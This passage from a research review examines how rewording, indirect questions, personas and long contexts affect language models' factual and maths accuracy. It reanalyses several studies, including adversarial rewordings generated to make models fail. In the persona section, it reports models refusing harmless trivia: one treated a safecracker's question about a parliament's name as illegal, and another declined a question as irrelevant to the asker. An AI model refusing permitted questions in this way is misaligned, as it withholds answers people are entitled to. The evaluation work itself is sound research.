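| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | at least 66% | 48.0% | 4.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar scores on the original problems in both studies, but their strict accuracy is more than twice as high on Faghih and colleagues' rewordings as on Thakur and colleagues'. The kind of rewording explains this difference better than the number of rewordings does. Faghih and colleagues changed only structure and tone, and checked each rewording for entailment in both directions. Thakur and colleagues also turned problems into programs, put them in the voice of a chef or a farmer, and removed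 content, and their check was looser. They used 20 rewordings per problem, compared with about eight for Faghih and colleagues, but random selections of eight still found 88% of the problems on which a model's result changed.

Qwen3-8B is a different case because its original score is already 45 points lower in Thakur and colleagues' results. Something in their set-up, perhaps a limit on response length, probably stopped the model from finishing its reasoning. That problem may explain its changes from right to wrong better than the wording does.

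A model can therefore have a small average loss and still have a low worst case. GPT-4.1's mean accuracy on GSM8K was 89.7%, so it failed about one wording in ten. If those failures had been spread evenly and independently over all the problems, about 64% of problems would have had at least one wrong answer among roughly nine wordings. Only 15.1% had both right and wrong answers, so ordinary rewording affected correctness on only a minority of problems.

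### Whether stronger models lose more

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity to wording doesn't decrease as models improve. In their results, weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain. Part of this imbalance comes from how they measure drift, and a short calculation shows how large that part can be.

Suppose rewording flips the same share f of right answers and of wrong answers. A model with accuracy p then loses fp and gains f(1 − p), so its net loss is

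fp − f(1 − p) = f(2p − 1)

If every answer is equally likely to flip, the expected net loss is zero at an accuracy of 50% and grows as accuracy rises. Phi-4 lost 59% of its right answers on GSM8K (55.2 of 93.4 points). If it had also corrected 59% of its wrong answers, its net loss would have been 0.59 × 0.868, or about 51 points, compared with the actual 49.4.

The last two columns of this table correct for the imbalance:

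| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Points lost | Points gained | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 94.8% | 56.8 | 4.2 | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 55.2 | 5.8 | 59% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 63.8 | 14.8 | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 45.6 | 42.8 | 94% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 9.0 | 37.6 | 100% | 41% |

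The two strongest models lost the smallest share of their right answers on both GSM8K and MATH-Hard. The models differed less on MMLU. A strong model's right answer is therefore usually more likely to stay right after rewording than a weak model's, although one would conclude the opposite from the net losses alone.

### Searching for a wording that fails

The rewordings so far came from models instructed to keep the meaning or to make a particular kind of change. A tester can also look for wordings that make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* trained a small model to do this, rewarding it for rewordings that kept the meaning of a factual question but made another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer wrongly. The paper instructed the trained model to use confusing phrasing, and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

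They then tried the rewordings on other models, testing each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows how often a model failed after one rewording, and how often it failed on at least one of five rewordings. SimpleQuestions is a set of 9,910 short factual questions.

| Model | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, any of five | TruthfulQA, one rewording | TruthfulQA, any of five |
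|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was much more stable than the other models, but it still failed at least one of five rewordings for 26% of the SimpleQuestions items it had originally answered correctly. Its failures also clustered on particular items. It failed 9.9% of the rewordings, and if those failures had been independent, 41% of the items would have had at least one.

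These percentages aren't comparable with a drop in mean accuracy. The test leaves out every question the model got wrong at first, so it counts only losses, and its wordings are deliberately awkward. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, one such rewording made 45.5% of right answers wrong. With Faghih and colleagues' ordinary rewordings, the same model's mean accuracy was 1.5 points below its accuracy on the original wording. Part of that difference arises because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones in mean accuracy, and part is presumably due to the awkward phrasing.

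The instructions matter more than the special training. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without the training, received the same instructions, and its rewordings turned 50.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers on TruthfulQA wrong after one attempt and 84.5% after five. The trained model's figures were 45.5% and 85.8%, so the training mainly allowed a small model to match a large one.

Some of the failures may also come from rewordings that changed the question. The automatic judge accepted 87% of the trained model's first rewordings of TruthfulQA questions, while people who checked a sample of 100 accepted 83%. That four-point difference hardly matters for a model that fails 48% of the time, but it could account for a good part of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate.

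### Model size, reasoning and training

Larger models are usually more consistent, though not on every test. In Faghih and colleagues' results for the Qwen 3 family, the mismatch rate on GSM8K falls from 17.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.3% at 14 billion. On TruthfulQA, it falls from 21.9% to 11.7%. The largest model, at 32 billion, does slightly worse than the 14-billion model on both sets.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* seems to show the reverse for small models. More accurate models were also more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less consistent among smaller ones (−0.51). Six of the small models may explain the negative correlation. They have almost identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on all six benchmarks, presumably because they chose the same option number every time. Doing so makes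 a model perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered larger models' scores more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on SQuAD and a set of medical cases. The MMLU result again depends on the weakest models. Gemma-3-270m scored 13.3% on the original questions and Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The 18 models that scored above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, with little visible difference by size. Their losses hardly varied with ability, which would also make sense if the synonyms had damaged some of the questions.

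Letting a model reason before it answers helps somewhat. Faghih and colleagues ran the six Qwen 3 models with and without long reasoning. Reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average, but did not remove the mismatches. Romanou and colleagues tried reasoning with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. It reduced the average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, although the model made fewer errors overall. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, however, found that reasoning made answers about 7% less consistent. That study had each model reason five times and took a majority vote, so chance differences between the attempts may have contributed.

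The strongest models in any of these experiments are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so the experiments don't measure how much wording matters for the stronger models released in the second half of 2026.

Training on reworded questions can also make a model more consistent. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller version of BERT to give matching answers to different patterns, using only three relations. On 25 other relations, agreement between patterns rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right with every pattern rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. *Hallucination-R1* trained Qwen3-8B on its awkward rewordings of SimpleQuestions, paired with the correct answers. The model's strict accuracy on new questions from that set rose from 6.1% to 16.9% and its mean accuracy from 21.2% to 26.4%, but its any-wording accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model got better at repeating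 answers it could already give under some wording, with no sign that it learned new facts.

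## Questions that reach their subject indirectly

The rewordings in the last section nearly always kept the subject's name, so a question about Germany still contained the word "Germany". An indirect question gives the model something else to do before it can recall the fact, and there are three main ways of making it do so:

| Kind of indirectness | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Described subject | What is the capital of the country that borders both Denmark and Austria? | Berlin |
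| Subject named earlier | Alex has just landed in Germany. What is the country's capital? | Berlin |
| Fact needed but not asked for | Which river flows through the capital of Germany? | The Spree |

A question that describes its subject takes extra knowledge to answer, in this case about borders, so it counts as the same question only by a loose criterion. When an earlier sentence names the subject, the model only has to connect "the country" with Germany, which takes reading comprehension. The river question requires knowledge of the capital, but its answer is a river, so it can't share the gold answer "Berlin" with the direct question. A model that has learned the capital will still fail if it hasn't learned the river.

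### Splitting an indirect failure into its parts

Suppose a model can identify the subject from its description for 90% of facts and answers the direct question correctly for 80%. If the two abilities are independent, it should answer 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the indirect questions correctly. If it actually answers 65% correctly, the wording gap is 15 points (80 − 65). Failures to identify the subject explain 8 of those points (80 − 72), and the other 7 are unexplained.

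The two abilities are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has read a lot about a country will probably both recognise its description and know its capital. Based on the two percentages alone, the model could do both for anywhere between 70% and 80% of the facts. An observed 65% therefore leaves between 5 and 15 points unexplained.

It's better to test the parts separately for every fact and then look only at the facts where the model got both right. Here are invented results for 400 facts that match the percentages above:

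| | Facts | Indirect question right |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 300 | 250 |
| At least one part wrong | 100 | 10 |
| All | 400 | 260 (65%) |

The model failed on 50 (17%) of the 300 facts for which it had all the necessary information. Researchers call this share the compositionality gap. The model may have guessed the ten correct answers in the second row, or it may have seen those indirect questions in training.

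Chance can inflate this measure too. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each part right on any attempt, it will get both parts right on a second attempt only 81% of the time. A tester could then find a gap of 19% in a model that has no trouble combining facts. Asking the separate parts a second time shows how much of the gap comes from chance.

### When an earlier sentence names the subject

The Alex-style prompts of Liu and colleagues always name the subject in the first sentence, so they test whether a model can refer back to it rather than identify it from a description. The January 2026 experiment used 1,742 facts covering nine relations, in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained as chatbots.

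Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to invent names for the characters and kept only those that never occurred in several large text collections. They later tried 50 real names from each language, which made no systematic difference. Within the English prompts, changing where the names came from changed a model's accuracy by about one point at most.

The table gives the English results, averaged here over the nine models from the scores that Liu and colleagues list for each relation.

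| Relation | Facts | Direct | With context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 336 | 90.3% | 85.0% | −5.3 |
| Headquarters | 51 | 81.3% | 76.5% | −4.8 |
| Native language | 130 | 94.9% | 90.8% | −4.1 |
| Country of which a city is the capital | 212 | 81.6% | 78.6% | −3.0 |
| Language spoken | 104 | 82.0% | 80.8% | −1.2 |
| Official language | 602 | 66.3% | 65.6% | −0.7 |
| Citizenship | 60 | 78.0% | 79.3% | +1.3 |
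| Continent | 212 | 90.6% | 91.9% | +1.3 |
| Manufacturer | 35 | 71.1% | 74.9% | +3.8 |

The average loss across relations was only 1.4 points in English and about 3 points in each of the other languages. Switching from English to another language lowered accuracy far more. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model answered 92.6% of the direct questions about capitals in English but between 65% and 75% in the other four languages.

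Liu and colleagues conclude that context consistently makes recall worse and that the loss is smaller in larger models. "Consistently" is too strong for English, because the three Qwen models each gained about 0.6 points with the context. The Llama models lost 4.7, 2.1 and 0.0 points in English, from smallest to largest, and the Gemma models lost 4.0, 2.4 and 1.2.

The differences between relations are also hard to interpret because each relation has only one contextual template. For manufacturers, the English gain of 3.8 points amounts to one or two facts per model, and in Japanese the same relation lost 8 points. The templates for the three relations with the largest English losses all end with a question about the character, such as which city Alex is in, rather than a direct question about the headquarters or capital. That could make them harder, but the template for spoken languages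 also ends this way, and that relation lost little.

The gold answers may also hide some of the effect. The facts come from KLAR, a dataset that Wang, Adel and colleagues built from an earlier multilingual collection in *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025). They left out relations with several correct answers but kept official languages, even though a country can have more than one (Switzerland has four). This relation supplies over a third of the facts, and in English every model, whatever its size, scored between 62% and 69% on it under both kinds of question. These scores look more like a ceiling set by the gold answers than a measure of what the models know.

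### What the scoring could have missed

Liu and colleagues accept a response only if it begins with the gold answer, so "Alex goes to Berlin" would be marked wrong when the gold answer is "Berlin". A question about Alex invites that kind of reply more than a direct question does, so the scoring rule alone could produce a difference in accuracy between the two phrasings. The worked examples in the prompt should mostly prevent this, but confirming that would require reading the responses.

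The paper's error breakdown doesn't settle the matter, because it gives the number of failures but not what the models wrote. It covers the three relations with the largest losses and counts the facts that a model got right directly and wrong with context. Combining these counts with the accuracies also gives the number of facts that went the other way:

| Model, questions about capitals | Lost with context | Gained with context |
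|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 33 | 9 |
| Llama 8B | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen 4B | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen 8B | 26 | 9 |
| Gemma 1B | 30 | 11 |
| Gemma 4B | 45 | 6 |
| Gemma 12B | 43 | 2 |

The losses of the two larger Gemma models are far too one-sided to be chance, but chance could easily explain the difference for Llama 8B and Qwen 4B. Liu and colleagues note that larger Gemma and Qwen models sometimes fail more often than smaller ones on capitals, and suggest that models store and access different kinds of facts in different ways.

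The template's wording may be a simpler explanation. There are 336 facts about capitals but only about 200 countries, so some of the subjects are probably states or provinces, but the contextual template always sends the character to "the country's political capital". If Alex arrives in Bavaria, the gold answer would be Munich, but a careful reader could well say Berlin. A larger model might make this "mistake" more often because it follows the wording more closely. Reading Gemma 12B's 43 wrong responses would show whether this happened.

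### Describing the subject in exam questions

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models at temperature zero on 100 questions from six MMLU subjects. The models answered each question in its original wording and in two versions that GPT-4o wrote. One version paraphrased the question in entirely different words, and the other described the key people or things through a property or event instead of naming them.

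| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy M and Karmakar emphasise that accuracy falls by 7.0 points from the original to the indirect questions, and attribute this to models having memorised the benchmark. But accuracy already falls by 5.1 points on the paraphrases, which still name their subjects. Describing the subject instead of naming it lowers accuracy by only another 1.9 points, or 0.8 if DeepSeek-R1 is excluded.

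DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and the sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, scored 67.7%. R1 is a capable reasoning model, so it is unlikely that it has almost no knowledge of these subjects.

A more likely cause is a fault in how the testers extracted R1's answers. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a program that looks for the answer letter in the wrong place, or a length limit that cuts the response off early, could produce nearly random scores. In another experiment from the same study, models had to fill in one missing word in each of 513 MMLU questions. The other five models succeeded at least half the time, but R1 scored 0.0%. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but they don't describe how they extracted answers, and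 a fault there would explain both results.

Reddy M and Karmakar's scores for the original questions are also inconsistent. They average 61.5% by model but 66.0% by subject, while the scores for the indirect questions average 54.5% both ways. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96 questions, or 16 per subject, except the original-question scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If those two models averaged about 69% on the original questions, instead of the 56% in the table, the averages by model and by subject would match. The drop would then be 11.5 points for indirect questions and 9.5 for paraphrases, but the difference between the two drops would still be 1.9 points.

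With 96 questions, 15% of which change between right and wrong, a test can reliably detect a net drop in a single model only if it is about 11 points or more. Only Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost more than that, at 14.6 points each, and both lost nearly as much on the paraphrases. The largest losses by subject, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, amount to about three questions per model. Reddy M and Karmakar also don't report checking that GPT-4o's versions kept the gold answer. The study therefore gives some evidence that heavy rewording lowers scores, but almost none that describing the subject lowers them further.

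### Recalling two facts in a row

Questions that combine two separate facts give a clearer test of descriptions. To answer the Denmark-and-Austria question, a model must identify Germany from its borders and then get from Germany to Berlin. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer, here Germany, the bridge.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, including one that asks for the capital of Hamlet's country. The models answered 19 or 20 questions correctly for each step asked separately, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. They typically stopped after the first step and answered "Denmark". With a second wording of the combined questions, they got 11 to 14 right. Gemma got 11 right with each wording, but only nine questions were right in both.

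Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the compositionality gap in much larger models. They used four tasks with 100 examples each, including naming the capital of the country a park is in and the birth year of a book's author. The model saw ten worked examples and then had to answer directly, without writing out the steps. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed to combine the steps in 72% of the items for which it got every step right, and the 405-billion version failed in 39%. The 405-billion version did no better than the 70-billion version.

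These gaps may be larger than for ordinary questions. The main prompts gave examples instead of stating a question, so a model had to infer from the examples that it should give, say, an author's birth year. The four tasks also included arithmetic and finding a word's opposite in Spanish.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the bridge inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In some tasks, they could detect it partway through the model's computation. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director, even when the model answered correctly. A correct answer to an indirect question therefore doesn't prove that the model took the two steps the question's author had in mind.

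Models may also have seen the combined fact in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) warns that this produces false successes, in which a model seems to combine two facts but only recalls the answer. For example, many texts mention both the song *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model could name her as the wife of the song's singer without first identifying him as John Lennon. The paper also warns of false failures, because models often can't combine facts that researchers have implanted through extra training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same pattern.

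### Why the second step fails

A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on facts about made-up symbols. The model learned all the single facts, but it could combine two of them only if the second had served as the second step of another question in training. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy on the combined question stayed near chance.

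In the Germany example, their explanation is that the lower layers turn the description into an internal representation of Germany, and the upper layers then have to look up its capital. But when the model learned the capital from direct questions, its lower layers looked it up and its upper layers only learned to pass the result on, so the fact isn't stored in the upper layers, where the second step needs it.

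Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four, so the text in effect went through the same layers twice. This let the model combine facts in all the cases they tested. Models without shared layers can also learn to combine facts, but Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the amount of training data these models need grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both findings come from small models trained from scratch, so they may not fully apply to commercial models.

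Language models can have difficulty combining facts at once, even when the prompt supplies them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave the birth years of three people and said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with. It then asked when one of the second three was born. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, reliably beat guessing, though some of the largest answered about half of the questions correctly when the prompt contained nothing else.

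### Recent models without written reasoning

Much larger models can now do some two-step recall without writing out the intermediate step. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tested models on questions that chain unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. The models had to answer immediately. Training text is unlikely to contain such combinations, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

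| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. This filler adds no useful information, but the model can calculate while processing it. Without it, accuracy on two-step questions fell to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Opus 4. Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off, so the post used a workaround and estimated a chance of just under 10% that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

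Scores also depend on which facts are tested. When the facts were better known, Opus 4's score on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A single figure for two-step recall therefore doesn't describe a model very well.

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, so it presumably answered fewer than 31% of the two-step ones correctly. It got 99.7% of the single steps right, so if errors on the two steps were independent, it would get about 99% of the two-step questions right. The post doesn't say whether the model also answered the single steps without reasoning. If it did, almost all of the loss must come from combining the facts.

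A later post from 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, shows the effect of replacing names with descriptions one at a time. Its author wrote 24 prompts and sent each at least 20 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. In one series, the models must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after this inventor.

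| How the question refers to Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the Danube is the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra has surely learned where Einstein was born, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the fall from 62% to 20%. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Repeating one question many times also gives little evidence about other questions, and the author chose this series because it was instructive. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The author suspects Astra does better because it runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues.

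### Letting the model reason first

A model that can write out its reasoning can name Germany first and then answer a direct question. Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the January post's questions right this way, including those with three and four steps. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, GPT-4o got every step right but the combination wrong on 49% of items, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Reasoning made less difference for DeepSeek's models, with 41% for V3 and 31% for R1. The tests allowed up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have been too few for some items.

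However, reasoning also helps with direct questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. The test was strict, since a model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of them reversed. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two reasons why reasoning helps with one-step questions. The extra tokens let the model do more computation, whatever their content, and mentioning related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. The first reason would also explain why counting to 300 helped.

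Telling a model to think step by step may add little if the model already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the instruction raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions.

A tester therefore needs to score both direct and indirect questions with and without reasoning. For example, if reasoning raises the direct score from 80% to 88% and the indirect score from 65% to 85%, the wording gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. Comparing the indirect score with reasoning (85%) to the direct score without it (80%) would wrongly make the indirect questions look easier.

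## Questions placed inside a longer story or message

The contexts that Liu and colleagues put before their questions were only two sentences long. People often write much more than that when they want to know something, and moving a question into a longer text changes several things at once:

| What changes | Example with the capital of Germany | How to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The question follows a page of text | Put blank space before a direct question |
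| Irrelevant facts | Alex slept badly on the flight | Add the facts but keep the direct question |
| Distance | "Germany" appears ten sentences before the question | Move the sentence about Germany next to the question |
| Details about the asker | "I'm a nurse planning a holiday" | Vary only the description of the asker |
| Several requests | The message also asks about the currency and the population | Send each request separately |
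| A longer response | The user wants a travel plan that includes the capital | Ask only for the name of the city |

A raw comparison between direct questions and long messages can't show which of these changes lowered accuracy. Suppose a model scores 80% on direct questions and 70% on the same questions in long messages. The added length might account for the whole ten-point drop, or the extra requests might lower the score by 15 points while useful background raises it by five.

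A long message can also make a fact harder to find when the model has to read that fact in the message rather than recall it from training. SLAQ, the experiments with backstories and most of the experiments on details about the asker test recall. The experiments on length, arithmetic stories and leading questions mostly use problems that state the facts the model needs.

### Five facts in one request

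In October 2025, ul Islam and colleagues published SLAQ, which tests what happens when a model is asked for five facts in one prompt. They chose 600 topics from Wikipedia, half popular and half obscure. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write five short questions about each topic, 3,000 in all, and to combine each set of five into one long request. In one request, the model has to discuss the Punic Wars, covering when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with. They checked all 3,600 prompts by hand and found faults in 77.

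Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions separately and in the combined form. Most got between 30% and 50% of the facts right either way, and all but the two smallest did better with separate questions. Nearly every model was either right both times or wrong both times on 73–78% of the facts.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance. If a model's two accuracies are about equal, two unrelated sets of results would agree with probability

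(1 + s²) / 2

where s is the signed alignment, which equals the sum of the two accuracies minus 1. Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51 across the models, so chance agreement was about 50–63%. The real agreement is clearly higher, but how much higher depends on the model. Here are the two ends of the range, assuming that both models had 75% agreement:

| | Signed alignment −0.01 | Signed alignment −0.51 |
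|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 63% |
| Right both times | 37% | 12% |
| Right only once | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong both times | 38% | 63% |
| Right both times, among facts right at least once | 60% | 32% |

ul Islam and colleagues describe the narrow range of agreement as an intrinsic property of modern models. But the weaker model in this table repeats only a third of its successes, while the stronger one repeats 60%. They have the same agreement only because the weaker model is so often wrong both times.

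Scoring errors may also account for some of the disagreement between separate and combined answers. The labels from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from a human annotator's on 8.0% of the separate answers and 5.2% of the combined ones. If those differences were all independent mistakes by the judge, about 12% of the facts whose two answers were both right or both wrong would get different labels, and an observed disagreement of 25% would mean a true rate of about 17%. The correction is probably smaller in practice, because the judge is likely to make the same mistake both times when the gold answer is awkward.

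In the combined requests, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model. However, the fifth fact that o3-mini picked from an article may be more obscure than the first. A similar decline on the separate questions would support this explanation, but the paper doesn't break down their accuracy by position. The first facts may have been easier, since models averaged 51.3% on them even within a long request, while most models scored 50% or less when asked one question at a time.

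Later parts of a request can also depend on earlier ones. The separate version of the last Punic Wars question asks what Hannibal crossed Italy with. The combined version asks what "he" crossed it with, so the model has to identify the general as Hannibal. This makes the question indirect, and a mistake in the fourth part can cause another in the fifth. Shuffling the five parts and naming the subject in each would separate the effect of position from both problems.

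ul Islam and colleagues also report momentum within a response. After four right answers, the fifth was right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers, accuracy fell to 24%. They see this as successes and errors reinforcing themselves, but differences between topics would produce the same pattern. For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance on every fact about popular topics and a 10% chance on every fact about obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 35%. If it gets four facts right in a row, the topic is almost certainly a popular one, so the chance of getting the fifth right is about 60% without any momentum at all.

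Even a flawless comparison of this kind would change several things at once. The combined prompt contains more requests and calls for a longer response. The instructions also differ, since each separate question came with the name of the topic and an instruction to answer in one sentence.

### Backstories before a question the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested how a backstory affects a model's answers about facts it reliably recalls. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked about the known facts again with different text before the question.

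One version only told the model to be accurate. Another told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob, who face a hard general knowledge test. Alice is smarter, half marks are enough to pass, and Bob has to answer her questions. The table shows the percentage of known facts that each model then got wrong.

| Model | TriviaQA, accuracy instruction | TriviaQA, backstory | Natural Questions, accuracy instruction | Natural Questions, backstory |
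|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.97 | 4.22 | 8.24 | 8.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.32 | 6.18 | 11.86 | 13.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.94 | 6.38 | 9.67 | 12.32 |

The backstory raised the error rate by between 0.25 and 2.65 points. That is a small increase for a story that has typing errors and more or less presents failure as acceptable. A neutral story of the same length would presumably raise the error rate less.

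Most of the errors also appeared with the accuracy instruction. For example, Llama first answered correctly that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but answered the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful responses. The prompts that established which facts a model knew contained three worked examples, while the later prompts contained only one. That difference may have caused some of the errors in every column, so comparing the columns is safer than relying on any single figure.

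Models also got different facts wrong under different kinds of prompt. For any two kinds, of the facts that a model got wrong under at least one, it got only 29–47% wrong under both. A tester who tries only one backstory will therefore miss many of the errors that another would cause.

### Details about the person asking

People often mention something about themselves before they ask a question. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a short description of the asker before questions from five datasets and compared the results with those for the same questions alone. Some descriptions fitted the question, and others were picked at random from a large public collection. For a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the fitting description was of a trainee researcher in the same field, and the random one was of an aspiring shipbroker.

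The table shows accuracy in percent without a description and then with a random one. PubMedQA asks yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research.

| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6 → 60.0 | 12.2 → 5.1 | 40.2 → 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89.5 → 88.3 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 45.0 → 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 → 92.3 | 31.5 → 31.4 | 53.2 → 44.1 |
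| Llama 3.2 | 78.5 → 78.4 | 4.5 → 4.0 | 48.0 → 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1 → 88.3 | 22.2 → 19.7 | 49.4 → 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 29.1 → 27.3 | 45.1 → 41.8 |

Claude Sonnet 3, from early 2024, lost from a third to more than half of its accuracy. The other models hardly changed on TriviaQA and lost less than 3 points on SimpleQA, but all did significantly worse on PubMedQA.

Many of these failures have little to do with recall. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which a random description changed whether the response was correct. In 868 of them, the model responded that it didn't know the answer to a question it had answered without the description, and in 206 it refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. One model refused to tell a Colombian swimmer who invented the hovercraft because the question had nothing to do with swimming. When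 a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities.

These models had been instructed to be objective question-answering assistants. Random descriptions reduced Sonnet 3's accuracy on SimpleQA by 89% without this instruction and by 58% with it. For Sonnet 3.5, the instruction reduced the change from 22% to 0.3%. A study that leaves out such an instruction may therefore measure a problem that adding two plain sentences would mostly solve.

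The asker's attitude mattered more than their occupation for Sonnet 3.5. Its accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 31.5% to 16.0% when the description presented the asker as a sceptic who demands evidence, and to 14.5% when it presented them as someone who believes anything they read. On the easier TriviaQA questions, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points with either description. Perhaps both descriptions made the model decline more of the questions on which its confidence was low, but confirming that would require separate counts of wrong answers and refusals.

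In TabFact, one of the five sets, the model is given a table and must judge whether a statement about it is true. Random descriptions changed accuracy on this set by at most 3.2 points, even for Sonnet 3. Perhaps a model is less likely to respond that it doesn't know when the prompt contains the information it needs.

### Length without a story

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, come closest to isolating the effect of length. They put filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question, using essays at first and later blank spaces. In the strictest version, they blocked two open models from reading the filler, so only the distance between the information and the question changed.

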